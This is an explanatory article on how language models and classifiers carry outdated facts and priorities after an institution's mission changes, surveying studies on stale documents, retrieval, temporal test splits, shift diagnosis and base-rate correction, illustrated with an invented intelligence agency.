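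These conflicts explain only a small part of the models' outdated answers. Without a date, each model favoured the predecessor in 53 or 54 per cent of all 8,746 cases, but only 101 to 596 cases were confirmed conflicts. In most of the other cases, either the model had not learned the successor's name well enough or adding the date did not change which name it favoured.

Where there was a conflict, putting a date in front of the question ("In 2024: ...") moved the successor's name into first place 61 to 81 per cent of the time. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so only 15 to 42 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the date, because the researchers had picked cases in which a date changed the answer. Still, the instruction is close to what an institution would write, and it usually failed even though the model could produce the right name. This is likely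 because writers in every year use "current" about their own time, so the word does little to single out the latest text.

Hossain and colleagues suspect that models answer with older facts because those facts appear more often in the training text, but they did not count the mentions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier experiments that fit this explanation. When a prompt gave a false capital city for a country, models were more likely to answer with the memorised capital if the country and the false city were both common names.

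The conflicts were also hard to predict. A detector based on the models' internal states did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.66. At least one of the four models had a conflict in 1,287 cases, but all four had one in only six, so a list of one model's conflicts would be of little use for another. The models were small, had no chat training and only had to favour one of two names, so the figures do not show how often users of a modern chatbot get outdated answers.

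A model's confidence is no better as a warning that its answer is outdated. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used 3,511 questions and six small chat models to study facts that had changed after a model's training data ended. Standard measures of confidence and consistency separated changed facts from unchanged ones with average AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.80 to 0.93.

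They also simulated a user who could check only a fifth of the answers. The classifier found 63 per cent of the outdated ones, a simple formula based on how often each position had changed hands found 49 per cent, and a standard confidence measure found 45 per cent. An agency that cannot inspect its model's internals might therefore do better to check the kinds of fact that change often than the answers with low confidence.

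### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

An instruction can change what a model states without changing other habits it learned from the same text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) showed this with verb tenses. A model is likely to continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2090 there" with "will". The model's grammar implies a current year, which is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. In 13 models without chat training, this year was on average less than a year away from the end of the training data.

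The researchers then told models that it was a different year, using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. Their main test used a model with one billion parameters that they had trained to expect such a prompt. When asked for the current year, it gave the year in the prompt 94.6 per cent of the time. The year its grammar implied matched the prompt only 1.7 per cent of the time. These are some of the results:

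| Year in the prompt | Year the model stated | Year its grammar implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |

Larger and newer models had the same problem to varying degrees. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the year given in the prompt, but its grammar matched that year in 53.3 per cent of trials. No other model's grammar matched in more than 40 per cent. Retraining on text with shifted dates moved the implied year only when the target was fairly close to the original. Direct edits to the model's parameters could change either the stated year or the implied year, but no edit changed both.

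The failure looks worse than it would be in practice, because most of the 351 years were far from any date on which someone would use the model. If people use a model two years after its training data ends, its grammar might be only two years behind.

The result matters more for how an agency should check whether an instruction has worked. A model told that espionage is now the top priority will probably name espionage when asked for the top priority, but that answer would be weak evidence that its rankings had changed. It might still score an ambiguous purchase of chemicals above an ambiguous meeting with a diplomat, because so much of its training text presents the chemicals as alarming. This is an analogy, since van Adrichem and colleagues did not test rankings. Verb tense may also be unusually hard to shift because it is one of the most common patterns in language.

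Some evidence suggests that models can apply written rules better than the grammar result implies. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a safety classifier that receives the relevant rules along with each item it judges. After an update, it performed about equally well on the original rules and the new ones. But its training included both sets, so the result does not show how it would handle a rule it was not trained on.

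Revised instructions can also have less effect when the prompt is long. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a revised set of instructions raised coding models' compliance with the new rule by 37 to 42 percentage points on 149 test questions when the prompt was short. The gain was only 7 to 28 points when the prompt also held about 15,000 or 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A priority list followed by dozens of intelligence reports would make a long prompt.

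### Searching an institution's own archive

Institutions often don't want to rely on what a model learned from public text, so they connect it to their own documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses them to answer the question.

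This has a real advantage after a change of mission. A new report becomes available as soon as someone adds it to the collection, with no retraining, and analysts can check the passages behind an answer. But similarity doesn't measure whether a passage is still true. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, explains that the old and new versions of a fact get almost identical similarity scores, so the search cannot tell which one is current. (Yadav's company makes an alternative product.)

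What an archive contains also affects what a search finds. In the invented agency's counterterrorism years, analysts correctly labelled 270 reports as being about terrorism and nine as being about espionage. Suppose an analyst now asks why a trading company would order precision sensors through a third country. If all 279 reports match the question equally well and the software returns ten of them, there is about a 72 per cent chance that none concerns espionage. The model could then write a well-sourced answer about bomb-making networks. The analyst would get better passages by mentioning espionage in the question, but would have to suspect it already.

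### When an outdated document overrides a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a model is often influenced by an old document even if it has already learned the newer fact. They collected 317 reversals, in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine that required judges to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws.

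The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. They then asked again with a short outdated document in the prompt. When the document had a neutral heading that gave its year, and the prompt included no advice on whether to trust it, a small Llama model got 30 per cent of the questions wrong and a small Qwen model got 37 per cent wrong. When the researchers instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the error rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. These comparisons used only 53 and 51 questions.

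With the instruction, the effect varied by subject. Across four open models, outdated documents overturned 66 to 91 per cent of correct answers in medicine, 20 to 62 per cent in law, 41 to 54 per cent in platform policy and 17 to 35 per cent in software. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to outdated documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested in June 2026, answered nearly all the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Newer models may do better.

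A model that changes its answer after being told to follow a document is only doing what it was told, but about a third of the answers also changed in the neutral test, which gave no such instruction. Institutions also have good reason to give the instruction. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied up-to-date medical documents instead, the documents corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers and made no correct answer wrong. Telling a model to rely on documents less would therefore make new documents less effective at correcting its errors, even though it would offer some protection from old ones.

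Telling models the date of a question did little on its own to help. In another experiment, the researchers gave models the same old document twice for each of 50 of the reversals, changing only whether the question was supposedly asked before or after the old advice stopped applying. The two largest models correctly switched from the old answer to the new one in only six and seven of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, one of these models switched in all 50 cases and the other in at least 47. The smaller models improved much less.

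Medical authorities and courts usually announce when they replace old guidance. Intelligence assumptions can expire without any announcement, as when a type of trading company stops being a sign of bomb-making, or when the US agencies' description of Bin Ladin as a financier went out of date. Intelligence archives therefore often lack explicit notices that old information has been replaced, which helped the large models most.

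Finding the newest document doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on invented facts that changed over time. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced an unrelated statement in the prompt with an obsolete one about the same subject, even though the prompt also contained the latest statement. Every answer that became wrong used the obsolete value. Ahmed and colleagues ordered the search results partly by date, which cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

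Old documents can also contain outdated instructions. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, often read a project's instruction file before they start. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that these files mix rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", with descriptions of the existing code. Agents treat both as instructions, so they follow an outdated description even when the code contradicts it. An old collection plan similarly mixes orders about what to look for with descriptions of how an adversary behaves. If a search returned such a plan, a model might follow both parts, although no public study has tested this with intelligence documents.

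### A lean towards cooperation

The studies of office-holders and documents test facts. Foreign-policy tests come closer to testing priorities, because their questions are about what a government should do. The best-known is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, working with the data company Scale AI. The researchers had experts write 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They then swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models available in 2024.

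In one scenario, two countries discuss a trade agreement on cars. Trade analysts expect it to reduce costs and prices, but labour groups fear that jobs will move abroad. The model must recommend joining or rejecting the agreement. Across the cooperation scenarios, every model recommended the cooperative option more than 75 per cent of the time for each of the five main countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India.

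CSIS's summary of the results, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, attributes this lean to how often "historical training data" discusses Western-led international institutions. It says the lean fits past norms but may not suit a time of sharper great-power rivalry. If this is right, the models have learned an old priority from that data as well as old facts.

The explanation is plausible, since much writing from the 1990s and 2000s was optimistic about trade and international institutions. But the researchers did not test it, which they could have done by training otherwise similar models on text from different periods and comparing their answers. The technical paper is more cautious than the summary and lists the training process and other model characteristics as possible influences alongside the data. Companies also train chatbots to be agreeable, which might produce the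 same lean regardless of when the training text was written.

The scenarios could be another cause. The car agreement comes with a forecast of lower prices, so a careful human might also recommend joining it. Jensen and colleagues did not compare the models with human experts, and they say these questions have no objectively correct answers, so a cooperation rate of 75 per cent is not an error rate.

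The same models gave less peaceful answers to other questions. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the seven recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. A general preference for the diplomacy of the past would not explain that pattern.

Later studies also have mixed results. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models in geopolitical simulations consistently explained their choices in terms of de-escalation and working with other countries. But *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes a crisis simulation by Payne in which leading models, playing rival states, never made concessions or withdrew.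 It also cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or rerunning it unchanged, changed the models' decisions. The lean towards cooperation may therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up the question.

### Outdated facts and outdated priorities

Researchers can measure outdated facts well because a fact has a date and a source. For example, they can look up when a new prime minister took office and count how often a model still names the predecessor. A priority is an institution's decision, so whether an answer is outdated depends on what that institution now wants. None of these studies gave a model a new list of priorities and tested whether it still ranked a set of reports by the old one.

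*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) has the closest design. It gives a model written principles and rules for settling conflicts between them, then reverses which of two values comes first, such as helpfulness or avoiding harm, while keeping the other rules and the user's request the same. An agency could run a similar test by reversing the priority of terrorism and espionage. But the values in the paper's experiment concern how a chatbot treats its users and don't come from an institution's former mission.

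Outdated facts can cause a wrong ranking even when the priority list in the prompt is up to date. Suppose the agency gives espionage a priority weight of 3 and terrorism a weight of 1. A report with a 0.40 chance of concerning espionage should score 1.20. If an old document leads the model to lower that chance to 0.10, the report scores 0.30 and drops below a report with a 0.50 chance of concerning terrorism, which scores 0.50. A manager who checked only the priority list would not find the error.

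### Government use

Governments already use language models widely. CSIS mentions the State Department's StateChat and two military systems, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using a newer platform, GenAI.mil, by June 2026. A model that drafts a report to Congress can also repeat an outdated description from an old document, although drafting is a different task from choosing which intercepts an analyst reads.

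The National Security Agency's plans are closer to triage. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency wants AI to help analysts search very large collections of data. The agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster".

Outsiders are unlikely to learn how well such systems cope with a change of mission. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 publications and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. They argue that the most consequential uses are the least visible, because governments want to hide their tasks and data from rivals, and vendors have commercial reasons to say little about failures.

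## Tests that show whether a model ranks by old priorities

An agency can test its own model even if outsiders cannot. The usual test is a random split, in which engineers set aside perhaps a fifth of the archive at random, train the model on the rest, and check its answers on the part they set aside. This shows whether the model has learned general patterns or only memorised its examples. But the test reports come from the same years as the training reports, so both have the same base rates, gaps in coverage and habits of labelling. A model could rank most espionage reports too low and still do well on the test, because the counterterrorism years produced so few of them.

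Repeated records can also make a test too easy when the data is split at random. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), several models scored almost perfectly at finding faults in computer logs, but most of the test records had the same event counts as a training record.

A time-ordered split largely avoids both problems. Engineers train the model only on records from before the mission changed and test it on records from afterward.

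### The same recalls, split two ways

Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, compared random and time-ordered splits on 54,165 US medical device recall records. The models predicted how dangerous each recall was, using the three classes of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the random split, the researchers set aside a fifth of the records. For the time-ordered split, they trained on the 43,403 records from before May 2021 and tested on the 10,762 later ones.

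The models were scored with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a class is high only if the model finds most of its members and wrongly assigns few other items to it.

| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.856 | 0.358 |
| RecallRisk-BERT (language model, two tasks) | 0.852 | 0.458 |
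| PubMedBERT (language model, one task) | 0.806 | 0.494 |

The models' ranking reversed on later records, where the model that had scored highest on the random split did little better than one that put every recall in the middle class. Such a model would score about 0.31 if the later records had the same mix of classes as the full collection.

Some of the drop may be unrelated to time. One recall can produce several records, so a random split can put some of them in training and others in the test. Atalay and Yigit-Sert did not separate this effect from real changes in the records. The FDA's mission had not changed either, so the study shows how much a random split can overstate performance but not how much a new mission would reduce it.

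Later cases may also be harder for any model, so Ji and colleagues tested old models alongside new ones. Comparing an old model's score with its score a year earlier suggested a shift in 72 of their insurance tasks, but their own test found no shift in 35 of those. For example, the 2017 model for a blood-clotting test did worse in 2018, but so did a model trained on 2018 data. An agency with enough labelled reports from its new mission should make the same comparison before concluding that its archive caused a drop in score.

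### Choosing the date and the labels

The result can depend on the cut-off date. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), Liu trained models on five days of records to predict clicks on online advertisements. A random split made their AUC look about 0.014 higher than it was on the next day's records. When Liu moved the five-day period forward by one day, the difference almost disappeared. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), which tests detectors of malicious Android apps, calls this "Temporal Luck" and recommends averaging over several cut-off dates.

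An agency can't average over many changes of mission, but it can run the same test at dates when its mission didn't change and compare the results. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the data up to each date, tested them on every later period, and arranged the results in a table they call a drift matrix. In an agency's matrix, a steady decline in performance would suggest ordinary ageing, while a sharp fall on reports made after the new priority list would suggest that the change of mission was responsible.

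Holzinger and Colletti also found that the model that is most accurate on data from its training years can lose the most accuracy on later data. They trained networks to identify the sex of American high-school students in portraits from 1905 to 2013. The most accurate networks were right nearly 93 per cent of the time on portraits from the years they were trained on, but lost about 14 points on later years. A very simple network lost only 7 points, though it started at 69 per cent and was still less accurate on the later portraits. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most types of model lost about 3 points.

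The training labels should be the ones people had at the time. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) explains why, using the example of computer code, which counts as safe until someone finds a flaw in it, sometimes years later. Training on the corrected labels gives a model information that nobody had on the supposed training date. The researchers rebuilt four datasets year by year with the labels known in each year, and tested five models on what people learned the following year. The models did not improve consistently as the data grew. Similarly, a test of how a model trained in 1997 would have performed must keep that year's official description of Bin Ladin as a "terrorist financier", even if someone has since corrected the file.

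The test set also needs a realistic mix of classes. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) sets out a test in which all the training files are older than all the test files. Half of the test files are malicious, so the plan includes repeating the test with far fewer malicious files, down to about one for every 55 harmless ones.

Time order matters most in the final test. Engineers can still use random splits while they develop a model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that random splits often produced better models than time-ordered splits.

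### Dividing a drop into its causes

A time-ordered test shows that performance fell but not why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method that splits the drop into a part caused by changes in the inputs and a part caused by changes in the relationship between inputs and answers. The method relies on inputs that are common in both periods, because the old and new relationships can be compared only on those inputs.

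An invented example with three kinds of report shows the idea:

| Subject of report | Share of old reports | Share of new reports | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 60% | 0% | 5% | none to measure |
| Trading companies | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Chip makers | 0% | 60% | none to measure | 50% |

The model's average error rises by 39 points, from 7 to 46 per cent. Only the trading-company reports appear in both periods, and the error on them rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Those 30 points are due to a changed link. Another 3 points (from 7 to 10) come from losing the easy chemical reports, and the last 6 (from 40 to 46) come from the unfamiliar reports on chip makers.

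Real inputs don't fall into such neat groups, so the method uses a second classifier to find the overlap:

1. Measure the model's average error on labelled old cases that were not in its training data, and on labelled new cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell from the inputs alone whether a case is old or new, correcting for any difference in the number of each.
3. Weight each old case by its probability of being new according to this classifier, and each new case by its probability of being old. Cases that clearly belong to their own period then count for almost nothing.
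4. Calculate the weighted average error for the old cases and for the new ones.
5. Put the four averages in order (old, weighted old, weighted new, new) and subtract each from the next. The middle difference is the part due to a changed link, and the other two are due to changed inputs.

The weights make both sets of cases resemble the same shared distribution:

p_shared(x) ∝ p_old(x) × p_new(x) ÷ (p_old(x) + p_new(x))

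This is large only for inputs that are common in both periods.

In one case study, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right 70 per cent of the time there but only 61 per cent in Maryland. Their method attributed 6.29 points of the drop to a change in the link between the inputs and having a job, and only 0.78 and 1.35 points to changes in the inputs themselves. The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people who looked identical to the model could have different chances of having a job. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was right 70 per cent of the time in Maryland.

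The result was very different for a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and then used on the general population. The method attributed 17.21 points to inputs that were rare or absent in training and almost nothing to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

A large middle term therefore doesn't prove that the world has changed, because the data may lack an important variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives missing variables as a reason changed links are common in tables of records. In an intelligence archive, the missing variable could be the unrecorded tip that led an analyst to open a dull report.

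The method needs some overlap between the old and new inputs. It also needs labelled new cases, though fewer than training a new model would take. It works only for measures that average an error over individual cases, which excludes F1 and also AUC, because AUC compares pairs of cases. An agency could use the method to explain why the probabilities got worse, but not directly why the queue is in the wrong order.

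An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to search for subgroups in which either cause has reduced the model's performance unusually sharply. Users set the minimum size of subgroup to flag. An agency would have to set it low, since espionage might make up only a few per cent of its reports.

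### A paired ranking test

These tests compare a model's answers with labels, so they don't directly measure priorities. If the labels are past escalations, a model can score well by copying old values. An agency could test priorities with matched pairs of reports. No one seems to have published such a test of an institution's triage model, so the design below is a proposal.

The test uses pairs of reports, one from the old mission and one from the new, matched for strength of evidence. Reports A and B, about the chemicals in a garage and the diplomat's meetings, match because each is ten times as typical of its own subject as of irrelevant material. The two reports in a pair should also be similar in length, language, reliability of source, and seriousness if true. Reviewers who have not seen the model's scores use the current priority list to decide which report in each pair should be read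 first. The model scores every report separately, as it would in the real queue.

If the list puts espionage first, the reviewers will nearly always choose the espionage report. Almost any mistake the model makes will then favour the terrorism report, even if it scores reports at random. The test therefore needs control pairs from two other subjects whose order on the list has not changed, such as nuclear smuggling and counterfeit goods.

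Suppose there are 100 pairs of each kind, and the model disagrees with the reviewers in 10 of the control pairs but puts the terrorism report first in 35 of the pairs where the reviewers chose espionage. That would count as bias towards the old mission, because a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model made about 35 mistakes in both sets, it would be a poor model, but there would be little sign of bias towards terrorism.

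The result would not show what causes the bias. If the model gives a separate probability for each class, engineers can compare those probabilities with the reviewers' estimates. Espionage probabilities that are too low would suggest that the model relies on outdated facts or base rates, or that the material is unfamiliar to it. If the probabilities are about right but the order is still wrong, the priority weights are the likely cause.

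The matching is the weakest part of the design. Reviewers who spent years on terrorism may overrate the evidence in terrorism reports, and they may also choose those reports too often in the test itself. It would help to use closed cases with known outcomes and to include reviewers who never worked on the old mission.

Matched pairs also can't show how many espionage reports the agency is missing. Atalay and Yigit-Sert recommend that future studies of recalls measure how many of the most dangerous ones a model finds when staff can review only a fixed number. To estimate what it misses in the same way, an agency whose analysts read 500 reports a day could measure the share of known espionage reports that the model ranks in the top 500.

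### When the answer key is out of date

Test sets also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of language models' factual knowledge, published between 2017 and 2023. One of them still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The researchers picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers, and put the questions to eight models.

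The main measure, the dataset drift score, is the share of these questions whose official answer in the test no longer matches the current one. As of 19 July 2025, it ranged from 24.19 per cent for Natural Questions to 63.78 per cent for BoolQ. Age alone does not explain the differences, since the oldest test, from 2017, scored 37.05 per cent.

The researchers also counted how often a test would have marked a model's up-to-date answer wrong. This happened on 7.56 to 24.06 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the test. GPT-4o mini was often among the most affected because it gave more up-to-date answers. These figures are approximate because reviewers judged the automated search correct in only about 90 per cent of the cases they checked.

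The same thing could happen with priorities. If an agency keeps a set of reference triage decisions from its counterterrorism years, a model with the old priorities will match them well. A corrected model will seem worse, and a cautious manager might refuse to use it. The agency would need people to redo the decisions, including those in the paired test, whenever the priority list changes.

### What monitoring inputs can detect

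Most of these tests require people to label or rank reports, so an agency can't run them every day. But it can monitor incoming reports automatically with the same kind of old-or-new classifier that Cai and colleagues use. If the classifier can easily distinguish this month's reports from the archive, the inputs have changed in some way, such as in language, source or subject. This is a good way to find material that the archive barely covers.

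But an alarm does not mean that the model is doing worse. In an experiment in *Splytters* (2026), a classifier told two sets of sentences apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), and the sentences in one set were about twice as long as those in the other. A model that judged whether the sentences were positive or negative was about equally accurate on both sets. Singh and colleagues warn that staff come to ignore alarms if negligible changes often set them off.

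Even when monitoring raises no alert, the model may be ranking reports wrongly, because the correct answer for an input can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, monitoring can't detect a new list of priorities, because the list changes how reports should be ranked without altering the reports. The agency knows the day its government signed the new list, so it can schedule the paired test for the same week.

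## Corrections and where they fail

Engineers can correct many of these faults, but each correction fixes only one kind. Raising the priority weight for espionage won't help a model recognize a new foreign service's reports, and adding training examples, however many, won't account for the government's increased concern about spies. A correction can make a ranking worse if another fault remains, as when the invented agency updated its base rates but its model still had an outdated picture of espionage.

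### Estimating the new base rates

An agency that knows how common each kind of report has become can rescale its model's probabilities without retraining, but often nobody knows the new mix. González and colleagues explain that estimating it by counting how many of this month's reports the model labels as espionage carries the model's errors into the estimate. If the model misses more espionage reports than it wrongly adds, the count will be too low.

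Engineers can correct the count with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. They measure these rates on labelled reports that the model did not train on. If only the base rates have changed, the error rates in the table stay the same.

Suppose the agency's classifier recognises 60 per cent of espionage reports and mislabels 10 per cent of terrorism reports as espionage. It now calls 45 per cent of relevant reports espionage. If s is the true share of espionage, then:

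0.45 = 0.60 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s)

s = (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.70

The true share is 70 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the raw count. With more classes, engineers solve one such equation for each class.

Dividing by 0.50 doubles any error in the 45 per cent figure. If that figure came from only 100 reports, chance alone could move the answer by about 20 points either way. The 60 per cent figure is uncertain too. If the agency measured it on only the nine labelled espionage reports from its counterterrorism years, its margin of error would be roughly 30 points.

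The equations can also give impossible answers. If the classifier called only 5 per cent of reports espionage, the estimated share would be minus 10 per cent. Sipka and colleagues found that negative estimates were common in practice. Their method picks, from the possible mixes only, the one that best fits the model's answers. In their Places365 test with lopsided training data, accuracy was 25.1 per cent without correction and 33.0 per cent when corrected with the true base rates. Correcting with their estimate gave 27.8 per cent, while the ordinary matrix estimate gave 17.5 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

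The main alternative is expectation-maximisation (EM), which works by repeated guessing:

1. Start with a guess at the new mix, such as the old one.
2. Use the guess to rescale the model's probabilities for every new report.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

In the example, espionage used to make up 10 per cent of relevant reports. With that as the starting guess, each report the classifier labels as espionage has a 0.40 chance of being so, and each of the others has a 0.05 chance. The average over the reports is 0.21, which becomes the next guess. Later rounds give 0.33, 0.44 and 0.51, and the guess eventually settles at 0.70. This matches the matrix estimate because the example uses only the classifier's final answers. In practice, EM uses the full probabilities, which contain more information but must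 be well calibrated.

Calibration can decide which method works better. In image tests with extreme changes in the mix, Zhang and colleagues found that EM's error was about three times that of a confusion-matrix method before calibration and a third smaller than that method's afterwards. But when Sipka and colleagues applied the same kind of calibration to a model with lopsided training data, accuracy after EM fell from 34.6 to 27.3 per cent. An agency with a lopsided archive therefore can't assume that calibration will help.

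Lopsided archives also make the matrix method unstable. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) tested the matrix method and EM on pictures from 100 classes. When the most common training class had about five times as many pictures as the rarest, the two methods had similar accuracy. At about fifty to one, the matrix method's accuracy ranged from 40.6 to 52.0 per cent depending on the mix of classes in the test pictures, while EM's stayed between 49.6 and 52.9. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the matrix method did better than EM, with 50.9 per cent against 46.0 in one setting.

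Hu and Barria's own method reached 52.8 per cent in that setting. It extends EM with an adjustable assumption about how uneven the new mix is likely to be. In the 100-class tests, a version that updates with each item took about 1,500 to 2,000 items to settle, so it could adapt within a day at an agency that receives 10,000 reports a day. It can adapt faster, but with less precise estimates.

Even a good estimate may not improve the results that matter most. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a classifier for an extreme new mix of classes, accuracy rose slightly but average recall across the classes fell significantly. The classifier wrongly assigned fewer items to rare classes but missed more of the items that belonged in them. They concluded that such rescaling is "not consistently effective". This is a serious drawback for triage, where rare items are often the ones an agency most wants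 to find.

All these tests changed the mix of classes but not the items within each class. Most estimation methods have been tested this way, according to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), and other kinds of shift have received much less attention. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and found no existing method that handled all of them.

In the earlier example, suppose espionage still makes up 70 per cent of relevant reports, but spies have changed their methods and the classifier now recognises only 40 per cent of espionage reports. It would label 31 per cent of relevant reports as espionage, and the formula, still using the old recognition rate of 60 per cent, would put the true share at 42 per cent. The agency would greatly underestimate how common espionage is because spies had become harder to recognise.

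An agency should therefore check whether the base rates are what changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) does this for loans, using the default rate observed later to test whether a change in that rate could explain a model's poor calibration. It treats such a change as only one possible cause. An agency could make a similar check with a random sample of recent reports that analysts have labelled.

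### When outcomes take years

Recent labels are most useful if they record actual outcomes, but some outcomes take years to arrive, so the cases with known outcomes are old. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) studies this problem with data on asylum seekers in the Netherlands. A model predicts how much each person would work in each of 35 regions, and a second program uses the predictions to suggest where to send each family.

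The outcome of interest was the share of time a person worked in the first two years. For people arriving in the summer of 2018, a model could learn two-year outcomes only from those who had arrived before June 2016. One-year outcomes were available for arrivals up to June 2017. The researchers combined the two:

1. Use the older group to learn how a person's background and first-year work predict work over two years.
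2. Apply this to the more recent group, whose first-year work is known, to estimate their two-year outcomes.
3. Train a model to predict those estimates from background alone, since new arrivals have no work record yet.

The invented agency could do something similar. Suppose that in its older files on trading companies, 60 per cent of the reports that a second source confirmed within a month turned out to involve espionage, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A second source confirmed 20 per cent of the old reports but confirms 50 per cent of recent ones. Based on the old files alone, the chance that a report involves espionage is 0.20 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). Treating every confirmed report as espionage would give 0.50. Combining the old espionage rates with the recent confirmation rate gives 0.35 (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1).

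In the Dutch data, the combined method's average squared error was 20 to 25 per cent lower than that of a model using only old two-year outcomes or only recent one-year outcomes. It also produced the largest predicted gains in employment over the real assignments, under which people had worked 14.26 per cent of the time. The gains from the model using only recent one-year outcomes were almost as large. All these gains were simulated, and nobody moved because of the study.

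Bansak and colleagues then deliberately damaged the data. When they shuffled half the one-year outcomes, the model using only those outcomes did far worse, while the combined method still beat the one using only old outcomes. When they weakened the older data instead, the combined method and the one-year model did about equally well. With both kinds of damage, all three methods performed about the same.

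The method assumes the link between early and final outcomes has stayed roughly the same. It can also mislead if the most recent year was unusual. Bansak and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, after which the older data may be more useful. They add that a large enough change, such as a disruptive new technology, could make all the old data useless.

Espionage is a further problem because the method is meant for changes that nobody is deliberately causing. A foreign service that learns how analysts confirm reports could plant false confirmation for its cover stories, and the link would break without any sign in the data. The agency also needs to know some final outcomes before it can use the method, and it may never learn them for the most successful spies.

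### Reading some reports at random

No calculation can supply examples that an archive lacks, but an agency can collect material specifically for training, as the US military now does with Chinese ships. Collection takes time and money even after it has been ordered. According to Breaking Defense, Terrence Busch of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the 2020 conference that his agency had spent years and a great deal of money learning to manage its data well, and that many people hadn't wanted to invest in such unexciting work.

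For reports that the agency already receives, an easier remedy is random review, in which analysts read a random sample whatever scores the model gave. If the agency receives 10,000 reports a day, a 5 per cent sample is 500 reports. If 7 per cent of all reports concern espionage, the sample gives analysts about 35 examples from the new mission every day, while the archive had only nine correctly labelled ones from the counterterrorism years.

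The sample also measures the base rates directly. One day's 500 reports would put the share of espionage at 7 per cent, give or take about two points, without a confusion matrix. The sample shows how many espionage reports the model ranks too low, and it weakens the feedback loop because the model doesn't influence which of these reports people read. The IRS's random audits offer similar advantages for studying taxes.

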